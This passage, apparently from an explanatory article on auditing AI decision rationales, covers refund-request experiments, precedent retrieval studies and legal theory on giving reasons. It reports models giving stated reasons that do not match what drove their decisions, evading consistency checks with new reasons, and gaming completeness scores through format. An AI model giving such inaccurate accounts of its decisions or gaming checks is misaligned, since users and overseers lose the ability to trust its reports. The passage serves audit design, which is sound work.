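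The model grants five of 40 new late requests that mention a gift in a plain message, and four when they don't mention one. When the auditor deletes the birthday from the original message but keeps the warm tone, the model still grants the refund in 17 of 20 runs. When the auditor rewrites the 40 plain requests in the same warm tone without mentioning a gift, the model grants 31. The tone made the difference, so the distinction the model gave is evasive. "Evasive" describes a pattern of decisions here, not a motive, because the model may have just generated the most respectable difference between the two texts, as it would for any pair.

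Evaluators can test whether the question itself is informative by swapping the outcomes in pairs of cases and asking the model to explain the swapped outcomes. If it justifies them as readily as the real ones, its explanations contain little information about its decisions.

### When the stated reason does no work

An evasive distinction doesn't show that the *original* reason had no influence. Lateness may strongly affect this model's decisions and still be outweighed by a charming message. A factorial experiment that varies lateness will settle whether it has an effect. If the model treats late and timely reports the same, its earlier decisions matched the stated reason only by coincidence.

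Some models seem to give reasons that don't match their actions, even within one answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas. AI judges classified the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The stages of the justification and the chosen action were strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to cite abstract principles for actions that fit a lower stage, such as following convention.

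A mismatch between an action and the stage of its justification is weaker evidence of a broken rule than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and a person at any stage may choose either action in a dilemma. Someone may refuse to steal a drug for a dying spouse out of fear of prison or out of respect for a universal right to property. Whether an action "fits" a stage therefore depends heavily on the judge. A more direct test is to ask people who haven't seen the choice which action the justification supports.

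*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) comes closer to such a test for safety policies. It asks a model to state its own rules, classifies them as absolute, conditional or adaptive, and checks them against the model's behaviour. Reasoning models kept most consistently to the rules they could state, but they failed to classify 29% of their policies, and their high consistency on the rest is not evidence about those.

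### When a departure is proper sensitivity to context

Researchers also criticise models for being too consistent. Kasat and colleagues regard it as rigidity that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) makes a similar criticism of six models that had to decide whether to report an offence. The models reported friends and relatives less often than strangers, and serious offences more often than less serious ones. But their decisions were closer to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions of what people do, which the paper treats as socially insensitive.

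Whether a model should copy people who shield their relatives is debatable, but the study shows why differing decisions can't all be counted as faults. A model that reports a stranger for fraud but keeps quiet about a sister's shove in a hallway may be weighing severity and loyalty in a way many people would defend. Wasson and colleagues likewise argue that rankings that shift with the severity of the wrongs may be defensible, and they criticize shifts caused by order more firmly.

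The rationale often determines whether a difference in context can justify a departure. In one dilemma about a burglary by a best friend, o3-mini wrote that "personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". If it later kept quiet about a comparable burglary because the burglar was its user's brother, that relationship could not justify the departure, because o3-mini had already rejected closeness as a reason not to act. If o3-mini had mentioned only the seriousness of burglary, it could still make an exception for the brother.

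Context sensitivity also has to be stable. If closeness affects a model's decisions, it should do so in the same direction across offences and regardless of which option comes first. A stable distinction may still be a bad one, such as the rule that a self-driving car should spare women over men, so repeated runs can't show whether a distinction is acceptable.

The auditor can work down the table below and stop at the first row that fits, but should check the last row in every case because it concerns the rationale as a whole.

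| Result of the tests | Classification | What to do with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the new case split, or mostly give the predicted result | Random variation | Keep it, and report how often the case goes each way |
| The result is stable but changes when the auditor rewords or reorders the same facts | Effect of wording or order | Report the presentations in which it fails |
| Most reruns of the original case now give a different result | Change of rule, unless the original result was a fluke | Retire it and test a new one |
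| The stated difference is only that an old fact is missing, and the narrower rule predicts fresh cases | Change of rule by reinterpretation | Replace it with the narrower rule, and record the original prediction as failed |
| The stated difference was already present in the original case, or fails on fresh cases | Evasive distinction | Record a breach and look for the unstated factor |
| The stated difference is new, favours the right side and predicts fresh cases in both directions | Sound distinction, if the ground is acceptable | Keep it and add the exception |
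| Varying the original reason over many cases leaves the decisions unchanged | The reason never mattered | Stop using it to explain or predict decisions |

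## When past decisions are shown to the model

Many deployed systems retrieve similar past cases and place them in the prompt beside the written policy. This is the most court-like of the three ways an earlier reason can affect a later decision, because the model can read what an earlier decider did. A past case has up to three parts that could influence the model: its facts, its recorded outcome and the reason for that outcome.

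Past decisions are often shown to the model without the reasons for them. In the tests in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), each precedent contained only an earlier message and the decision on it. According to *GLARE* (2025), which describes a system for predicting court judgments, earlier systems typically included only the facts and final judgment of past cases. GLARE adds some reasoning, but it is written by a language model that has been given the correct charge, so it may not match the court's reasoning.

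### An audit that separates outcomes from facts

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an audit that changes either the recorded outcomes or the facts of past cases, and nothing else. They wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased policies of real organisations, including Airbnb, Apple and the US tax service. The model received the policy as a numbered list of criteria, a short fact sheet about the request and sometimes three past cases. It had to apply the written criteria and answer APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason.

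To select close calls for the audit, the researchers first had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 310 candidate requests four times each without showing it any past cases. They kept the 65 requests that it approved one, two or three times. Four runs are a coarse filter, since a request that the model approves only 5% of the time has a 19% chance of being kept. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 requests had approval rates between 25% and 75%. Recorded outcomes had about as large an effect on the other 41, so including them didn't matter much.

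The researchers then wrote six near-copies of each request to serve as past cases. Three were strong claims, whose facts call for approval under the policy, and three were weak claims, whose facts call for denial. Three annotators who did not know the intended answers judged 70 of the near-copies from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended answer every time.

Finally, the researchers showed the model the three strong or the three weak claims, with all three marked APPROVE, all three marked DENY, or no outcome at all. Let $a_{s,A}$ be the approval rate for the new request beside strong claims marked APPROVE, $a_{w,D}$ the rate beside weak claims marked DENY, and so on, with $0$ for no outcome. The *label effect* is

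$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{s,A} - a_{s,D}) + (a_{w,A} - a_{w,D})\right],$$

and the *facts contrast* is

$$F = a_{s,0} - a_{w,0}.$$

If $L$ is positive, the model's decisions move towards the recorded outcomes. If $F$ is negative, the model approves a request less often when it appears beside strong claims than when it appears beside weak ones.

### Ten minutes of hot water

In one request, a guest rents an apartment for five nights and finds that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. She reports it on the first day with a video. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour, and she stays. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but not minor inconveniences.

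In the weak claims, the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests used up the hot water themselves by leaving the tap on for an hour, or the guest complains three weeks after checkout with no evidence. In the strong claims, the host cancels the day before arrival, there is no hot water at all during a winter stay, or there is no running water. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each of these conditions:

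| Past cases shown | Recorded outcome | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 of 6 |
| Weak claims | DENY | 0 of 6 |
| Weak claims | APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| Weak claims | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Strong claims | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

The reasons changed with the decisions. In one run, shown the claim alongside weak claims marked APPROVE, DeepSeek wrote that the hot water was "a special amenity that does not function". In another, shown it alongside unmarked strong claims, DeepSeek called the problem "a minor inconvenience". Both reasons apply the same criterion to the same facts. A guest given either reason would think the policy had decided her claim, when the choice of past cases had. An auditor who turned the second reason into a rule would predict a refusal for the next guest with ten minutes of hot water. That prediction would be wrong if the system happened to retrieve weak claims for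 her.

### How seven models responded

DeepSeek approved 51.5% of decisions when it saw no past cases. With past cases, its approval rates were:

| Recorded outcome | Beside strong claims | Beside weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points beside strong claims and 44.6 points beside weak ones, so $L$, the average of the two, is 39.1 points. The effect was positive under all nine policies. In a separate test with invented policies, the effect was 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned before answering and 55.1 points when it did not.

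Yao and colleagues also tried two instructions. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect to 29.1 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will disregard recorded outcomes just because the prompt tells it to.

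Six other models decided the same requests. Many of the original near-copies differed from the request on some other criterion, as with the cancelled booking, so the researchers also wrote a second set that changed only the criterion that made the request a close call. These are the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, second set |
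|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect for Opus, Terra or Sol, and with the second set Sol moved slightly away from the labels. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the other models. Still, Opus and Sol did not have fixed answers, since in the facts contrast unlabelled past cases moved their decisions on the same requests by about 40 points. An average label effect near zero can also hide effects on single requests. With the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals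 on 11 requests and lowered them on 20.

The facts contrast was clearly negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets. It was also negative in DeepSeek, though the result with the second set could have been chance. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, but their data don't distinguish between them. A model may use the strong claims to work out what the new request lacks, or the strong claims may raise the standard that a request has to meet, much as an average essay gets a lower mark after a run of excellent ones.

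To test whether wrong records would cause harm in a working system, the researchers put all 780 near-copies in a store and let a keyword search choose three for each request. Reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. When they removed a request's own near-copies from the store, the shift was 15.6 points. This is probably a better guide to real systems, because few of them store three near-copies of each new request.

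Opus and Sol showed no such shift, but they agreed with the human annotators less often when they saw retrieved cases than when they saw none, even with every outcome recorded correctly. Agreement fell by 20 points for Opus and 15 points for Sol. The annotators' answers are an imperfect standard, since the policy did not directly decide most of these requests. Still, correcting every outcome in the store does not make the past cases harmless.

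### Why following an outcome is not following a reason

A decider can follow past outcomes in a principled way without knowing the reasons for them. Under the result model, if the host had to compensate a guest for a crooked shower head, the guest with ten minutes of hot water has a stronger case and should be compensated too. If a guest with no hot water at all was refused compensation, she should also be refused. But a past decision does not settle a new claim that is stronger than the one it refused or weaker than the one it approved.

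DeepSeek's approval rates fit this pattern poorly. Compared with showing no outcome, marking the strong claims DENY lowered approvals by 28 points, as the result model would suggest. But marking the weak claims DENY lowered them by 26 points, although those refusals don't settle the new request. DeepSeek seems more likely to have copied the outcomes of cases that resembled the request than to have inferred that the organisation was strict in general. If it had inferred general strictness, refused near-copies of a *different* request under the same policy should have had a similar influence. With those, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, an effect that could be chance.

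The hot-water request shows that copying past decisions leaves out the reasons for them. One of the three weak claims fails because the fault is trivial, another because the guests caused it, and the third because the complaint is late and unproven. None of these grounds applies to a guest who reported a small tank on the first day with a video. A decision-maker that followed the reasons for the refusals would have treated those refusals as irrelevant to her claim, yet DeepSeek refused it in all six runs.

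*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system at the social media company Xiaohongshu that is designed to follow the outcomes of past decisions. It retrieves the 16 stored posts most similar to a new one, then gives the new post the most common label among those that are similar enough. The system also stores a rationale for every past decision, but only for auditors to read, so rewriting the rationales would not change any of its decisions.

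The system is still accurate. A policy change altered the correct labels of a fifth of the 50,000 posts in the researchers' dataset. After they updated the store, precision averaged over four risk levels was 82.9%, down from 84.6% before the change. A system can therefore treat similar posts alike even if its stored reasons don't affect its decisions.

The facts contrast pushes a request away from the result that the past facts call for, whereas precedent pulls similar cases towards the same result. The model isn't following an outcome or a reason when it sees past facts with no decision, because it has no outcome to copy and no ruling about which facts outweigh which. This complicates the simple test of running a case with and without a stored ruling. If the ruling comes with the facts of the earlier case, the difference between the runs combines the effects of the facts, the outcome and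 the reason, and the contrast might cancel a real effect of the reason.

A test can also vary only the name of a precedent. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and asked models to choose the correct legal holding from five. The choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of the cases, depending on the model.

### Earlier conversation and stored lessons

An earlier decision can also influence a model by remaining in the conversation. In one test, Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek the past cases as its own earlier messages, as user messages or as search tool output. The label effect was between 40.8 and 46.3 points in all three forms, so DeepSeek does not seem to have given its own apparent decisions much more weight than those from other sources.

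Long conversations can change a model's positions more broadly. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate the topic with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases. In tasks where each available action implied a position, GPT-5's actions shifted in 40.6% of cases. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the researchers chose questions on which models often disagree, and GPT-5 could have had only a weak preference on many of them.

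A model's positions can shift without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4's stated positions on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts from the opposing side. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions shifted in 24.9% of cases and its actions in 40.0%, so asking that model whether it still held its view would have understated the change in its behavior. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may shift less. But an auditor whose system holds long conversations should test some cases at the end of one, since a rationale given in the first message may not predict a decision made after the fiftieth.

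Some agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, write lessons after each task and read them before the next. A lesson resembles a rationale because it states what to do in future and usually why. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons turn chance events into rules. In each of 256 invented tasks, a model could use either of two tools, and a log of past runs showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which the better tool failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool.

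Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of tasks, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The rate was 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the chance failure. Not all of these choices were clear errors, because a recent failure could reasonably suggest a continuing fault unless the log included a statement that failures were independent. The effect was much smaller in tasks with that statement. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices.

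In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the advice was to switch tools after an error *within* a run, but the later session applied it to the first choice of the next run. The model had followed a stored reason but read it too broadly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that agents can extend a correct earlier exception to a case it does not cover.

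Changing the instruction for writing lessons can help. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and let the model write that nothing needed to change, the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that reasons matter. In another condition, the stored note was an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed it, and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers. Yet lessons written after a chance failure led these models to use the worse tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of tasks, respectively. The lessons may have had this effect because they gave reasons, but they could also repeat that the tool had failed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

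### Isolating the reason

To find out whether a past reason influences a model, an auditor has to show the model the same past case and outcome in three versions: with no reason, with the original reason, and with a different reason for that outcome. No published study appears to have made this comparison, though several have made part of it.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, showed an image-screening model past cases with and without their rationales. Cases with rationales raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.170 from a baseline of 0.552, and cases without them raised it by 0.154. The rationales therefore added little to the score, but they could still have changed many decisions if the improvements and new errors roughly cancelled out. The study also didn't test the past cases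 with a different rationale.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models six worked examples before each question. The examples had no explanations, matching explanations, or explanations swapped between examples. On average, accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower with swapped explanations than with matching ones that the researchers had selected for faithfulness. So the content of an explanation can affect accuracy. But a swapped explanation usually doesn't support the answer beside it, so accuracy may have fallen because the examples made no sense. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model moved towards the answer that the stated reason implies.

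The auditor can run the full comparison on the refused lamp refund. The customer reported the crack late and had opened the package, and either ground could support the refusal. In the first version, the model sees only the facts and the refusal. The second version adds that the shop refused "because the fault was reported late", and the third instead gives the reason as "because the package was opened". The model then decides two kinds of new request: late reports on lamps in unopened packages, which only the lateness reason covers, and timely reports on lamps in opened packages, which only the package reason covers. The shop's terms must leave the model some discretion, because under a strict deadline the model would refuse every late request in all three versions.

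Suppose the model refuses new requests at these rates:

| Reason shown with the past refusal | Late, unopened | On time, opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Reported late | 75% | 40% |
| Package opened | 50% | 70% |

The effect of the reason's content is the average rise in refusals when the stated reason covers the new request instead of the other kind:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.75 - 0.50) + (0.70 - 0.40)\right] = 0.275,$$

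or 27.5 percentage points. With 50 requests of each kind, four runs per version and the same assumptions about variation as in the complaint experiment, the margin of error is about 7.5 points. The past facts and the past outcome are the same throughout, so the contrast and the pull of the label can't produce this difference.

The version with no reason shows how the effect arises. In the example, each reason raised refusals of the requests it covered and lowered refusals of the others, as expected if a stated reason limits which requests a precedent applies to. If both reasons had raised refusals of both kinds of request equally, the calculated effect would be zero, and the model would have become stricter because the refusal came with a justification, whatever it was. If all three rows were the same, the reason would have made no difference, and the auditor could reverse the recorded outcome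 to see whether the model was using the past case at all.

Extra text can itself change a model's answers. To control for this, the auditor can give the version with no reason a neutral sentence about as long as the reason, such as one about the date of the decision. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar control, random text of the same length, for studies of how examples change a model's internal activity.

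The word "late" may also draw the model's attention to lateness even if the model doesn't treat lateness as a reason. To check, the auditor can mention both facts each time and swap which one is given as the reason. In one version, the shop refused "because the fault was reported late, not because the package was opened", and in the other, the reasons are reversed. A model that reacts only to the words should treat both versions alike. The auditor should also use many past cases, since the lamp case may be unusual.

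A further test is needed to show whether a model treats a reason as its own commitment. The auditor can present the same refusal and reason as the model's earlier decision in half the runs and as an employee's in the other half. If the reason has the same effect in both, the model is responding to it as it would to anyone's advice.

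## Making a rationale bind, and whether it should

An operator can try to make a model's stated reasons bind its later decisions. It can store past rulings and show them to the model, check each new decision against the old ones, or have the model trained to follow its reasons. These measures cost money and reduce flexibility, so they are worthwhile only if a stated reason should govern later decisions.

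### Why giving a reason creates a commitment

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", that a court commits itself when it explains a decision, because a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. He restated the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that they carry one whenever rain is forecast. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools in Topeka were unconstitutional because separate schools are inherently unequal, and that reason covered every segregated public school in the country.

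People who give a reason imply something about cases they have not yet seen, and others plan accordingly. Schauer compares this to promising, because it is wrong to lead people to rely on something and then undercut it. The commitment is only presumptive, meaning you can depart from it if you have a reason. If you tell a friend that you give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may ask you to support another charity that does the same. You can refuse because the charities differ or because you have run out of money, but you owe the friend an explanation.

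Courts don't always honour such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept homes from buyers of certain races. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes the state's action when a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a racist clause in a will, or a shopkeeper who calls the police to remove Black customers as trespassers, but the Court was unwilling to apply it to those cases. Lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court would not apply its reason to other cases that the reason covers.

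A stated reason is more like a promise from the operator than from the model. A customer who reads that she was refused a refund "because the fault was reported late" may report the next fault early, and may buy from the shop again on that understanding. The shop sent her the reason and benefits from her trust, so it owes her either the treatment she was led to expect or an explanation. This holds even if a language model cannot promise anything. But the shop owes this only to people who knew of the earlier reason. Anyone else has to appeal to equal treatment and ask why the shop refused them a refund when it gave one to someone with the same complaint.

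Schauer does not conclude that courts should always give reasons, because a court that gives one restricts itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee. A broader reason restricts it more. Trial judges rule on most objections without explanation, and juries give no reasons for their verdicts. An operator can similarly tell customers that an explanation describes one decision and sets no rule for later ones, though customers then have less reason to care about the explanation.

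### When consistency repeats a mistake

A court that follows an erroneous decision repeats the error, and soon there is a line of erroneous decisions. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, quotes Thomas Hobbes's objection that "No mans error becomes his own Law", and argues that consistency between decisions has no value in itself.

Suppose, for example, that the model wrongly refused the first of two customers. Equal treatment seems to require it to refuse the second, but that would wrong a second person without helping the first. If the first refusal was right, the model should refuse the second customer for the same good reason, even if the first had never existed. Either way, the earlier decision doesn't change what the second customer deserves. Peters also rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that courts owe consistency to *integrity*, the ideal that a state should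 act on one coherent set of principles. Peters allows courts to follow precedent only on pragmatic grounds, after weighing the benefits against the burdens.

In practice, this leaves much room for consistency. A 30-day limit is no fairer than a 35-day one, but customers can plan only if the shop keeps to the one it chose. Inconsistency is also a useful warning. When two similar cases come out differently and nobody is sure which result is right, at least one decision may be a mistake, and someone should review both. Making the second decision match the first would remove the warning without correcting any mistake.

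The first case may also be a poor guide to later ones. Holmes praised the common law because, as Schauer quotes him, it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Schauer (2005), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, doubts that this is a merit, because a court tends to think the dispute in front of it is more typical than it is. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, partly blame this on the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They add that officials who write rules in advance have the same trouble when reacting to a notorious event. *Judges as Rulemakers* finds the argument about these risks persuasive but suggests that Schauer's overall verdict on the common law may be too severe.

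Before adopting a rationale, an operator can reduce this risk by checking what the rationale would imply for each of a hundred logged requests, which courts cannot do.

### How decisions can bind and still leave discretion

Judges seem to feel bound by precedent, yet their politics also help predict their votes. *The Binding Force of Law*, a draft paper by Sigstad and Spamann, offers a formal model in which both are true. It treats the law as the set of all rules still compatible with past decisions.

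Suppose the shop asks customers to report faults "within a reasonable time", and only the delay matters. The model has granted a refund after 10 days and refused one after 45. Any cutoff between the two fits the record. The model must therefore grant a refund after 8 days and refuse one after 50, but it may do either after 25. If it refuses at 25 days, that rules out every later cutoff, and the model has less discretion next time.

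In the general version, each case is a list of $k$ numbers, $z$, that describe its facts. A rule consists of weights $w$ and a threshold $c$, and the plaintiff wins if $w \cdot z \geq c$. If $F_t$ is the set of rules still available before case $z_t$, and the court reaches result $d_t$, the set afterwards is

$$F_{t+1} = \{(w,c) \in F_t : \text{the rule } (w,c) \text{ gives } d_t \text{ for } z_t\}.$$

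A decision is lawful if at least one remaining rule produces it. Sigstad and Spamann assume that judges who decide unlawfully lose more in their colleagues' esteem than they gain from the result, so each judge chooses the lawful result he or she prefers. Law that depends on more facts takes more cases to settle, and a test with five factors needs at least six cases.

The final rule can depend on chance. Sigstad and Spamann illustrate this by swapping which of two judges decides which case, but changing the order of the cases can be enough. Suppose the shop's model is inclined to refuse a request made after 20 days and to grant another made after 30. If the 20-day request arrives first, the model refuses it and must then refuse the 30-day request. If the 30-day request arrives first, the model grants it and must then grant the 20-day request too. Neither sequence breaks a rule, but both customers'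 results depend on who wrote first.

A language model's first answer may be random. An operator that stores a single answer to a close call can turn a chance result into policy, so it should run the case repeatedly and have a person decide if the answers are split.

The paper explains how outcomes bind later decisions but leaves the effect of stated reasons to a later draft. Its explanation also depends on judges facing disapproval from other judges. A language model has no colleagues to disapprove of its decisions, so the operator has to supply some other check.

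### Checking new decisions against stored ones

Showing a model old rulings may not be enough, since some models follow the recorded outcome and ignore the reason. A separate program can compare the reasons directly. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) gives a formal test, based on the reason model of precedent, that would suit such a program.

Suppose an earlier decision favoured the shop for reason $R$, and a new one favours a customer for reason $R'$. As before, $X_c$ contains the factors that favoured the first customer, and $Y_s$ the factors that favour the shop in the new case. The two decisions are inconsistent if

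$$R \subseteq Y_s \quad \text{and} \quad R' \subseteq X_c.$$

In words, the reason that won the first case is present again, and the reason that wins the new case was also present in the first but lost. The program would flag the late refund that the shop's model granted because the lamp was faulty and the customer was loyal, but not the one it granted because of the helpline's advice.

The test also covers intermediate steps. A decision may conclude from a 45-day delay that the report was late, and then give the lateness as the reason for a refusal. Di Florio and colleagues attach a rule to each step, so an earlier ruling about what counts as late can bind later decisions even when other facts leave the final result open. When stored rulings conflict, an operator can give priority to those a human reviewer has approved, as a substitute for the rank of courts.

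This check ensures that no two stored decisions contradict each other in their stated reasons, if someone has labelled the facts correctly. It can't show that the reasons influenced the decisions. If the system responds to a flagged conflict by asking the model to try again until its answer passes, the model may keep its decision and give a different reason that merely evades the conflict. It is safer to send the conflict to a person and keep the first reason on record.

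### Guiding a model by cases instead of rules

Past cases can also replace some of the written rules developers use to guide models. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that legal theorists and AI developers both face the problem of using language written in advance to direct powerful decision-makers in situations nobody foresaw. Judges extend patterns from precedents, as models do from training data. When several extensions are possible, both need something more to choose between them.

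Caputo pairs two ways of supplying it with two theories of law. *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training a model with a list of written principles, resembles Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law through its underlying principles. Case-based methods, in which a developer builds a *case repository* of situations and the responses that people judged right, resemble Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. These methods are attractive partly because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. Caputo favours a more sophisticated combination of rules and cases. The parallel between precedent and training data is loose, though, because most training text lacks the authority that a court gives a precedent.

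Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared cases with rules directly. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and two groups of crowd workers rated how toxic posts were. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which ones were good precedents, and the procedure then derived the answer from the outcomes of those cases. Language models did the same tasks. The table shows how much more often the answers matched the group's own recorded judgments when they came from precedents, in percentage points:

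| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |

The researchers also asked people to decide freely after reviewing the precedents. In the first four groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents need to be binding. The evidence is suggestive, because they compared free decisions with rule-based ones and report no direct test against decisions bound by precedent. In the AmItheAsshole community, however, free decisions beat rule-based ones by 20 points.

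The precedents in this study included outcomes but no reasons, so the gains don't show that rationales help. The study also measured accuracy against each group's own past judgments. Cases evidently convey a group's practice better than its guidelines do, but they would convey a bad practice equally well.

Developers' published specifications mix principles, reasons and examples. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic explains the reasoning behind most of its guidance and asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the whole document most coherent, which is close to Dworkin's theory. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates its principles with sample conversations, many of which pair a better reply with a worse one and comment on the difference. The reasons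 in these documents come from the developer, and neither company's document sets up a record of the model's own rulings that its later answers must follow.

### Training a model to reason consistently

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained small open-weight models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases. A larger model, which could see the correct judgment, first wrote a four-step rationale for each training case, going from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. The small models learned to imitate these rationales. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for predicting correctly, including all four steps, and writing steps that fitted together.

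To test whether the reasoning responded to the facts, legally trained collaborators took 500 cases and changed one decisive fact in each, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. They checked whether the model's statute, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model met this test in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after only the first stage of training and 43% before any of this training.

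The order of the training rationales mattered a lot. When the larger model could start from the answer and reason backwards, the fully trained model's rate fell from 83% to 60%. Its score for predicting sentences fell only from 0.551 to 0.522, so measuring ordinary accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem.

These differences are large, but a high rate doesn't prove that the written reasons drive the predictions. A model could react correctly to the quantity of drugs and still write a rationale that had no effect. The test also had no matching set of irrelevant edits, such as changing the defendant's name in the same cases. If a model's predicted sentences varied from run to run, some would move the right way by chance, and irrelevant edits would show how often. The 17% of cases that failed would matter a lot in a real court, and Kang and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system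 would need expert oversight.

A developer can train away a mismatch between a rationale and a decision by changing either one. Suppose a refund model cites only lateness but is also harsher on people who have complained before. The developer could train it to mention the complaints, which would make the rationale more honest, or to ignore them, which would make the stated reason bind. Ignoring them is better here, since complaints shouldn't count. If the unstated factor were bad advice from the helpline, the developer should keep its influence and train the model to mention it. A reward for agreement between reasons and decisions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

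### Consistency that is not worth having

Any penalty for contradicting earlier reasons encourages the model to give vague ones, such as "in view of all the circumstances", which commit it to nothing. Courts sometimes have a similar but more legitimate motive when they narrow their reasons to keep their freedom in later cases. An operator can discourage vagueness by requiring every stored rationale to settle some minimum number of cases from a fixed list. If the minimum is too high, it will push the model towards sweeping reasons that it ought not to follow.

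A model can also be too rigid. If it refuses every late request, it is consistent and predictable, but it will refuse even a customer whom the shop's own helpline told to wait. Part of the training reward in Kang and colleagues' study encouraged this kind of rigidity. It scored how well a sentence fitted the charge, and gave the highest score to sentences near the average for that charge, whatever the facts. This part made up only about 6% of the total reward, while accuracy made up 75%, so it probably did little damage. With the proportions reversed, the model would have learned to give everyone the average sentence for their charge. An operator should therefore include test cases in which people agree that an exception is right, and count wrongful refusals separately from inconsistencies.

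Training can also teach a model to write rationales that merely suit the test. Kang and colleagues rewarded the presence and length of each reasoning step, then reported completeness as one measure of success. A model can improve its completeness score just by writing in the expected format. They acknowledge this problem and tried other measures, including having three legal experts rate the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which model had written it. The experts accepted 77% of the charge steps from the fully trained model, compared with 59% from the model with only first-stage training, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The general precaution is to keep some tests out of training and replace them once developers start to optimise for them.

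### Who may overrule a rationale

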